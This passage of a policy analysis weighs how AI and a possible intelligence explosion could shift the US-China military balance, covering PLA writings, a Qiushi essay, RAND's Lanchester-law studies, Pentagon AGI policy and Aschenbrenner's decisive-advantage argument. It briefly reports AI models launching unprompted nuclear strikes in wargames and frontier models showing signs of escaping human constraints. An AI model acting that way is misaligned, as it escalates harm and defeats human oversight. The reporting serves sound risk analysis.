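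Chinese military writing occasionally connects intelligentized warfare with AGI. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read PLA Daily's 2023 articles on military theory. He found a prediction that AI in future wars would upgrade itself at high speed, and a claim that AI could not surpass human intelligence until a "technological singularity" arrived. He reports no mechanism or date for either. The writers were mainly interested in what would follow for tactics and command.

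### Overtaking on the bend

The PLA struggled to keep up with the information revolution in warfare and fears that AI could open another "generational gap" between it and the US military. But many of its thinkers also see an opportunity to overtake. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". He also used the phrase "overtaking on a bend" (弯道超车), which compares a period of change to a bend in the road, where a car that is behind can pass the one in front.

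The military argument is that a rival trying to match the United States in aircraft carriers, advanced aircraft and the experience of using them together will stay behind for decades, but that part of the US lead will lose its value if AI changes what counts as military strength. Kania gives the example of a drone swarm large enough to overwhelm a carrier's defenses. China is well placed to compete this way because it leads the world in producing cheap drones. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reversed the old fear of falling a generation behind and wrote of creating a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. PLA Daily's theorists express this ambition in a slogan that Takagi translates as "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war".

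Andrew Marshall would have found this idea familiar, because it relies on new ways of fighting and doesn't require China to build the best AI. But it fits badly with a fast takeoff. A technological shift helps the country that is behind only if it is close to the leader when the shift comes. If AI research began to accelerate itself, the leader, which in 2026 would be an American company, could widen its lead before then. The shift that PLA writers hope will cancel America's advantages could then add to them.

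### Admitted obstacles and the charge of overestimation

Chinese authors discuss the shortage of reliable data more concretely than any other obstacle. AI systems learn from examples, and the PLA has no recent combat experience to supply them. Underwater sensors collect little, complex air battles are rare, and an enemy will plant false signals in the data the PLA does collect. Researchers propose generating artificial data and designing algorithms that learn from small samples. Authors in PLA publications also worry about hidden backdoors in AI systems, attacks on the power plants and computing centers that run them, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options his software selects.

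The PLA's officers are another weakness. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. None of the articles in CNA's survey proposed using AI to compensate for these shortcomings, and several authors in RAND's later sample wanted better-trained officers because AI would demand more of them. AI could still look like a way around weak commanders. Kania noted that senior commanders already tended to use information technology to bypass their subordinates and direct units themselves.

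Some American experts have concluded that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses and overestimate what it can do. Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, checked this claim against all roughly 370 theory articles PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with intelligentization. He found many warnings about unmanned weapons escaping control, biased training data, unintended first strikes, and crises that escalate faster than political leaders can act. The writers also listed the limits of ChatGPT, which could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data.

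The theorists reply that today's AI is the wrong thing to measure. They argue that enough data and a large enough model can produce abilities that smaller systems lack, and that ChatGPT had shown this. One article gives the example of London, which once had 300,000 horses and no solution to their manure until cars made the problem irrelevant. On this view, AI could also make many problems of conventional war irrelevant.

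Takagi accepts that the PLA knows the risks but thinks it may still be betting too much on one technology. He compares it to the air power theorists of the 1920s, who believed that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. As a counterexample, he notes that Germany developed blitzkrieg in the same decade, when tanks were still immature, and later defeated a French army with more and better tanks. His survey shows what PLA theorists have read and thought about, but a warning in a newspaper column may have no effect on what the PLA buys. AI's progress since 2023 has supported the theorists' view of what larger models can do, but the PLA still lacks combat data.

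### Rong and Hu on AGI

On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily published a full-page article on AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both work at the Joint Operations College of the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's decorations, and Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays by 2020. These details come from an English translation with commentary, posted on the online forum LessWrong as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*.

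Rong and Hu begin by rejecting the view that large AI models only make existing weapons somewhat better. They concede that cyber weapons also raised high hopes and now look overrated, but they think AGI is different. It would react faster and know more than any person and, "more importantly", would disrupt by accelerating scientific and technological progress. They add that AGI develops in short cycles and evolves continuously. This passage comes closer than any other PLA writing described here to the concern behind takeoff models, but it is very brief. Rong and Hu don't say which sciences would speed up, by how much, or whether AI research would be one of them.

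Rong and Hu's argument about striking first is more developed. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, and some scholars infer that AGI would make war rarer by reducing such mistakes. Rong and Hu answer that AGI would remove some uncertainty but add a new "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and unpredictable. Better predictions could also make leaders overconfident. Because Rong and Hu expect AGI to favor the attacker, they conclude that striking first becomes the best defense, which makes both sides less safe. Some writers covered in CNA's survey had already argued that AI would make first strikes easier, but they mostly presented this as an opportunity, while Rong and Hu present it as a cause of war.

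They are equally uneasy about using AGI as a deterrent. They argue that an AGI weapon loses much of its deterrent effect if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving up this authority entrusts human lives to a machine. They cite wargame research in which large AI models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all. They say AI must remain under human oversight and "aligned" to human values, but offer no method for either.

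The article concludes that the PLA's priorities should include learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Kania had found a similar concern in the PLA in 2017, about a "technological surprise attack" by the United States. An editor's afterword adds that nobody can halt technological development, but that each time people believe they are 90% of the way to general AI, they may find they have barely passed 10%.

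PLA Daily's editors check articles against military and Party positions, so they must have found the argument acceptable. But the article appeared on a page for military theory, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had run more than 70 installments by April 2023. It is best read as the considered opinion of a very well-connected teacher of senior officers, not as a statement of PLA plans.

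*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* also led to no visible follow-up work. According to its translator, PLA discussion in 2025 and 2026 moved to practical matters such as buying AI systems, linking them to command networks and deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The RAND review, which covered the month the article came out, found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or escalation in PLA publications. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether PLA researchers lack interest, write about such risks only in restricted journals, or leave them to civilians. The review's choice of journals may explain some of the gap. *Tactical Missile Technology* is unlikely to publish an essay on losing control of AI, and Takagi found both concerns in PLA Daily's theory pages in 2023.

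### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Even if the PLA says little about AGI, the Chinese state might be trying to build it. Western analysts mostly think the government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI. Their main evidence is the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 and reads as industrial policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little sign of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, and that the story of a race served Western companies. Kyle Chan, one of the experts in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, noting that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi did not use the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

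Matthew Johnson argued the opposite for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, in October 2025. He wrote that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy, and relied heavily on policy documents that contain the words 通用人工智能.

The dispute is mainly about the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many jobs, as current chatbots can. A city government that promises to support 通用人工智能 might want to build a humanlike mind or to have its factories use chatbots. The translator of Rong and Hu thinks much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by writing out the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defined as intelligence on a par with humans.

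Chinese has a clearer term for anything beyond that. The People's Daily commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi discuss 超级人工智能 (super artificial intelligence) separately from 通用人工智能 in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI", 2026). An official plan that set 超级人工智能 as a goal would be much stronger evidence for Johnson's view than the phrases he relied on.

The adoption reading is much better supported for the civilian government than for the armed forces, because Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no insight into China's defense sector. It doesn't describe the companies at all. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of the AI company Zhipu has described a similar goal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and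 the chief AI scientist of the Chinese technology company Tencent was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chips are the main constraint. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

The two readings are therefore more compatible than the debate suggests. Beijing could concentrate on adoption, let companies pursue AGI with the chips they have, and pass anything useful to the PLA through military-civil fusion, its policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The US government might escalate needlessly if it wrongly believed China was racing for AGI, or be caught by surprise if it dismissed the possibility.

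### The Party journal's warning

On November 16, 2026, the idea of an intelligence explosion appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continual self-evolution, and that traditional assessment methods can't predict the limits of their abilities. Qing Yuan later writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

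Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that shortens decision times. Eleven days later, the journal's website ran the same passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the essay, so the warning was not included by mistake.

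jacquesthibs reports that other readers think the essay expresses the journal's own view and does not mark a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", a rush of new abilities without a feedback loop. The essay mentions machines with unexpected goals and a threat to survival, which makes the stronger sense more likely, but it does not explain how an intelligence explosion would work. Its byline gives no affiliation, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone in the armed forces contributed to the text.

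Official language in the preceding months was mixed. In mid-September China dismissed American warnings of AI doom as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Three weeks later, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) described a Chinese AI safety framework that warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The framework, like the *Qiushi* essay, is a civilian document.

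The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It calls for keeping AI under human control, a principle that Xi and President Trump also discussed that week, but not for slowing AI down. It promotes the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as the places to make rules, and it criticizes countries that impose export controls in the name of security. The warning that no state can handle the danger alone supports that diplomacy, which may be one reason the journal printed the essay. Because trust between the major powers is low, the essay recommends that they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It lists military AI among the areas where cooperation has stalled.

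## The view that adoption, not invention, decides military advantage

Most Western defense writers agree with the PLA's theorists that AI will change warfare. They expect the advantage to go to the armed forces that use AI best, even if another country builds better AI. On this view, adoption is the hard part, because a military has to buy a technology, learn to use it, reorganize around it and field it in quantity. Many militaries have failed at this long after the invention was common knowledge. Automated AI research would speed up only the invention.

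### The historical argument

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made the best-known military version of this argument in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He held that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the armed forces have to reorganize to use it. Expensive innovations favor rich, established powers. Those that require major reorganization can hurt these powers, because successful organizations are reluctant to change. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies used them much more effectively.

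Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through many industries. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over the Netherlands and France in the Industrial Revolution mainly to the slow spread of iron machinery through the British economy outside cotton textiles. Histories of the period often focus on textiles, the fast-growing new industry of the time. Ding's book, which also covers American, German and Japanese cases, concludes that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's ability to spread them, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

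RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. According to the paper, national security circles imagine a sprint that will end within a few years, when the first country introduces AGI. The paper instead proposes an "AI diffusion marathon," a contest over decades with no obvious finish line. A government that believes in the sprint will concentrate on a few leading laboratories and on keeping their secrets, while one that believes in the marathon will put more effort into training ordinary engineers and getting existing models into factories, hospitals and supply depots.

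The history is better evidence about national power over decades than about the outcome of a war. Mechanization took generations to spread, so a country that started slowly had time to catch up. But a state that needs ten years to catch up can still lose a war or crisis that comes sooner.

A narrower version of the adoption view doesn't rely on the Industrial Revolution. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the AI race alone guarantees no economic or military benefit. A state also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would produce something worth having, such as profit or success in war. The paper describes six such theories. It is useful to ask for one from anyone who infers military dominance directly from a lead in AI research.

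### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), by seven RAND researchers, is the most detailed attempt to work out what AI would do to war. It breaks warfare into four "building block" competitions rather than trying to predict a future war as a whole. The four are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. The researchers use historical cases, simple mathematics and reasoning about what no amount of intelligence can overcome to examine how each competition would change if human brainpower stopped being a bottleneck. They call the result a preliminary assessment.

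Burdette and colleagues assume that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI, so they compare different ways of using a technology that both have. This is a reasonable description of 2026, when Chinese models are some months behind American ones, but it rules out a runaway lead. If one side's AI research were ten times faster, the difference between the two sides' AI systems might matter more than how either side used them, and a study built on this assumption can't show whether it would. RAND as a whole isn't committed to the assumption, since another of its studies lists a sudden AI-enabled "wonder weapon" among five security problems that AGI could create.

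### Why numbers count twice

For the contest between quantity and quality, Burdette and colleagues use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Suppose side A has A units, each of which destroys enemy units at rate a, and side B has B units that do so at rate b. Then

A's losses per minute = b × B

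B's losses per minute = a × A

The difference a × A² − b × B² therefore stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. Fighting strength is thus quality multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

For example, a force can match an enemy whose units are each four times as good by having twice as many units. The enemy's 100 better units have a strength of 4 × 100², or 40,000, and the force's 200 ordinary units have a strength of 1 × 200², which is also 40,000.

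ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND example in which 300 robotic fighters meet 950 cheaper, simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. A side's strength is its lethality per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. By this formula, the drones win and about 300 of them survive. The margin is narrow, though. With 850 drones, the fighters would win with nearly 100 survivors.

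RAND's nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that quality advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three Mustangs per jet were enough to offset it. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine to one is about the largest quality advantage any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

AI changes this calculation by making aircraft cheaper. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones cost about as much as 200 J-20s. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to make up for its poorer equipment, but with robots it might spend less and still win.

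The same figures show how much better a leader's weapons would have to be to make up for smaller numbers. The price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 drones. Outnumbered 4.7 to 1, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal as a drone (4.7 squared) for the two forces to be evenly matched. That is far above RAND's historical ceiling, but the ceiling comes from a war between countries whose engineers worked at similar speeds, so it is weak evidence about an opponent whose research had run decades ahead.

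The law has limits. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, explains that Lanchester's equations favor concentrating units only until they run out of room to move and fire. The equations also assume continuous fire, which roughly describes a tank or a fighter but not a one-way attack drone, which can strike only once. And a drone that lacks the range to reach the battle adds nothing to the number that gets squared. The law is therefore much more useful as a reason to doubt that a small force of excellent machines would be unbeatable than as a prediction about any particular battle.

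### Hiding, command and cyberspace

Burdette and colleagues think AI could make the battlefield more confusing, although many officers hope it will find everything there by combining satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. The hiding side will have AI too. They describe "fog of war machines", an idea published in the online security journal War on the Rocks in 2019. Such a system would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while satellites were out of view, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, but AI could make deception routine.

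Part of this argument is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. More computing power therefore doesn't guarantee an answer in time to matter. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Many real cases are easier, and a commander can often manage with an approximate answer, so the hiding side would have to keep producing hard cases. The report's simpler argument, that even a superintelligent system can't analyze information its sensors never collected, is more persuasive.

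Burdette and colleagues think armies that adopt AI will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to push armies toward a single machine general or toward swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and AI would make both more capable without giving either all of the other's information.

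Burdette and colleagues are more hopeful about cyber defense. Attackers have an advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. If AI can write software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have fewer to exploit. But AI systems also become targets, and an enemy who takes over the system that monitors a network may gain control of the network.

Based on these findings, Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience." Shifting to mass would be the hardest change, since the United States has spent decades buying small numbers of excellent aircraft such as the F-35, at roughly $80 million each. It would have to manufacture drones in very large numbers, as China already does, accept losing them, and stop adding expensive features to them. Burdette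 and colleagues conclude that exploiting AI will be as much an organizational challenge as a technological one, and that the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best. Andrew Marshall said much the same about earlier revolutions in military affairs.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has made rapid adoption its official policy. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins." He wanted the department to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also gave the armed services 30 days to deliver current catalogs of their data to the department's chief digital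 and AI officer. To speed up AI delivery, he created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows it, unless Congress put that requirement into law.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the strategy as an attempt to rebuild the department around the idea that the side that learns and deploys fastest wins. The idea was already common. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, had predicted in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) that a force able to change its tactics overnight would crush one stuck in a multi-year procurement cycle. Allied thinking is similar. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the United Kingdom, concluded that whether military AI brought risks or opportunities would depend on how quickly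 and effectively states adapted.

Hegseth also accepts that adoption decides the contest, but he wants a sprint rather than a marathon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on defense legislation, quotes his statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The word "alignment" could refer to the behavior of AI systems or to agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, an alignment researcher would want to know how he compared the two risks.

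Moving this fast may even delay adoption. Steckler's (2026) Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian forces and defense companies. He agrees that the Pentagon should take more risks but wants it to modernize testing and oversight, not eliminate them. He argues that soldiers will not rely on a system they don't trust, so if the Pentagon cuts testing, its own units could avoid the tools it buys.

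The 2026 US campaign against Iran gives some evidence of how far adoption has gone. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes but did not bring strategic success or change how America fights. This fits the adoption view well, because a leading AI model sped up an existing way of fighting. But it is only one campaign, against a much weaker opponent.

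### A committee on AGI

Congress has asked the Pentagon to look further ahead. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff will co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. Congress did not list the under secretary for policy, whose office deals with defense strategy and nuclear deterrence, though the secretary can add representatives of other offices.

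The committee has six tasks:

- to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- to analyze the likely course of technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs;
- to assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- to work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
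- to develop a strategy for adoption and oversight that covers money, staff and people's ability to override AI;
- to prepare defenses against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must submit a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on December 31, 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of June 30, 2026, there was no public evidence that the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so it may have been working in private. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and a late start would leave time for only three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members might hand the work to subordinates with less power to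 settle disputes. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

Section 1535 mentions AGI repeatedly but never mentions automated AI research or an intelligence explosion. The committee could consider both when it forecasts the path to AGI, but the law doesn't require it to ask how fast AI would improve once AI systems did their own research.

In June 2026, North Carolina congressman Harrigan offered an amendment to the next year's defense bill that comes closer to that question. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer, and it includes self-improvement in its definition of AGI. Pentagon staff would have to sort advanced AI into tiers by its most dangerous abilities, one of which is research that produces "increasingly powerful artificial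 intelligence."

Harrigan's text is also much more specific than Section 1535 about what the Pentagon should do. It calls for wargames on AGI crises, plans for responding to them, and a group of analysts to track China's progress and write a classified assessment at least once a year. The Pentagon would have to consider running its own highly secure project to build AGI. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend periods of at least 90 days at AI companies. Within a year, planners would have to work the findings into the military's contingency plans. The amendment is evidence that detailed ideas about AGI have reached Congress, but it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon believes because it comes from one member.

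### What security leaders told OpenAI

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) draws on interviews that OpenAI staff held with senior national security leaders and experts on the economics of AI. Interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, said that AI's military impact depended less on the technology than on "the assimilation process." He compared a military that struggles to assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert thought that leaders already had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends letting commanders experiment with the technology themselves.

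Not everyone put adoption first. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, said the most important thing was "to get there first," so that the country could turn AI into real advances as fast as possible. But he also described the alarming case as a rival integrating everything well. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict the outcome.

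OpenAI stands to gain from governments adopting AI, and it chose whom to interview. But its paper also contains one of the clearest arguments against relying on adoption alone.

### A technology that does its own research

Past technologies did not improve themselves, so a country that was slow to adopt iron machinery or naval aviation fell behind only as fast as human researchers improved the technology. If AI does the research, slow adopters could fall behind much faster. An army might then spend five years learning to use a system well and still lose to an opponent that used a far better one clumsily.

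Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with submarines. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. Before the last one first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when that submarine retired. No armed force has the structures or experience to deal with a century of military science every decade. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues admit that very few measurements exist of how much AI speeds up science.

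They also describe how one side could gain a sudden advantage without new weapons. Some military moves look good at first but turn out badly several decisions later. A side whose AI can plan far enough ahead could set traps that lure its opponent into such moves, because the opponent's AI can't see the trap. Small improvements in planning might therefore make little difference until the AI can plan as far ahead as a typical trap requires, at which point another small improvement might make a large difference.

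The usual reply is that armed forces still have to be bought, trained and supplied, steps that takeoff models leave out. Steckler's paper is good evidence for this reply because it considers what would happen if a government tried as hard as it could. He uses autonomous drones as a test case and finds eight kinds of bottleneck. A total war against China would ease most of them, since leaders would fund research generously, shorten reviews and overcome resistance in the ranks. But the United States would still depend on Chinese drone parts that have no alternative yet, and it would still have to build factories and connect the new machines to everything else. Software-only tools are easier to build and spread, though Steckler expects them to run into technical limits and institutional inertia too.

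His finding also supports the opposing view. If war would remove most of the barriers, then most of them come from habits and procedures, which a government could change without a war if it were frightened enough, perhaps by the belief that a rival had set off an intelligence explosion. The remaining barriers are mainly physical work and training, and the time those take will vary greatly between a cyber tool and a fleet.

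Adoption also affects how much a military could gain from an intelligence explosion. Steckler argues that using autonomous drones to full effect would require new doctrine, force structures, training and supply chains, and that the next war may not leave time to create them. An army that had already made these changes with mediocre AI could install a much better system as a software update, while one that had waited for the better system would still have to make them.

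## The view that the first state to reach AGI may win a decisive prize

The adoption argument assumes that armed forces will have time to adopt AI. Some security writers doubt this and think the first state to reach AGI could gain so much, so quickly, that its rivals would never catch up. They have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. This is much rarer than a first-mover advantage, which is any gain from getting to a technology first.

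### A lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the takeoff argument to security readers in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He starts roughly where takeoff models stop. He argues that once AI does its own research, the leader will have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than any person, and can put many of them to work on weapons. A century of military progress could then take less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles and supersonic fighters a couple of years later.

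Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

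But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, so the war is evidence for the value of a lead in fielded weapons. Aschenbrenner still has to explain how a lead in AI would become a military advantage, and he describes two ways. In the slower one, robot factories multiply and build the leader millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The Lanchester square law would not count against the leader, because its machines would be both better and more numerous. The faster way is hacking, which needs no factories. If only months separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI, the leader might shut down a rival's forces before widely deploying its own new systems. Aschenbrenner therefore considers it plausible, though not certain, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

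He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, drones the size of mice could sabotage missiles on the ground, and cheap interceptors could stop any missiles the enemy still launched. Together, these methods would have to stop nearly every warhead, since a handful could destroy several cities.

A lead is also worth less if a rival can steal it. Aschenbrenner expected Western companies to stay well ahead in algorithms, which he thought might soon be equivalent to having 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal the key methods, or steal a copy of a finished automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. He also expected China to build power plants for data centers faster than the United States could.

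Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously and thinks a developer may have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it can trust its systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay ahead, but a country with a two-month lead could not. In his view, racing early gives a country time to be cautious later. The plan fails if the rival speeds up in response, because the lead then never grows long enough to allow a pause. Aschenbrenner still sees no alternative. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it.

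Hopkins (2022), then a major in the US military, had already raised some of these ideas in *Singularity Race*, a master's thesis that the Army's Command and General Staff College accepted five months before ChatGPT came out. The thesis, which is student work and not official doctrine, takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and places it in the history of military revolutions. Historians Hopkins cites count five of these, from the modern nation state to nuclear weapons. In each case the first adopters gained an advantage that lasted until others copied them. He thought superintelligence could start the next one and end American dominance if an adversary controlled it. In his outline, the adversary would use it partly to prevent, destroy or degrade everyone else's superintelligence.

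### The call for a Manhattan Project

A similar argument reached Congress in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission can only advise, but all 12 members voted to approve the report.

Although named after the Manhattan Project, the commission's proposal described contracts with private companies rather than a secret government laboratory. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear deals with AI, cloud and data center firms. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX rating" to goods that AI developers need. This is the highest priority in the system that determines whose orders American suppliers must fill first.

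The commission defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what researchers call superintelligence, and much harder to reach than AI that can do most people's jobs. A program with that goal would almost certainly have to automate AI research along the way. The recommendation doesn't mention automated research or how the government would keep control of the resulting AI.

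Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. But a country can exploit a technology that someone else invented, so his argument supports being first to adopt a technology at least as well as it supports being first to invent it. A freelance journalist described the commission's evidence as "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race to build superintelligent AI* (2024). Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course.

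### RAND's five problems

RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd treat a decisive prize as one danger among several. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented their ideas to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers, "at the touch of a button". He then described five problems:

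- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly produce a capability that overturns a military balance by itself, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in cyberspace.
- **Systemic shifts.** The balance of power might change as some states adopt AGI more successfully than others.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
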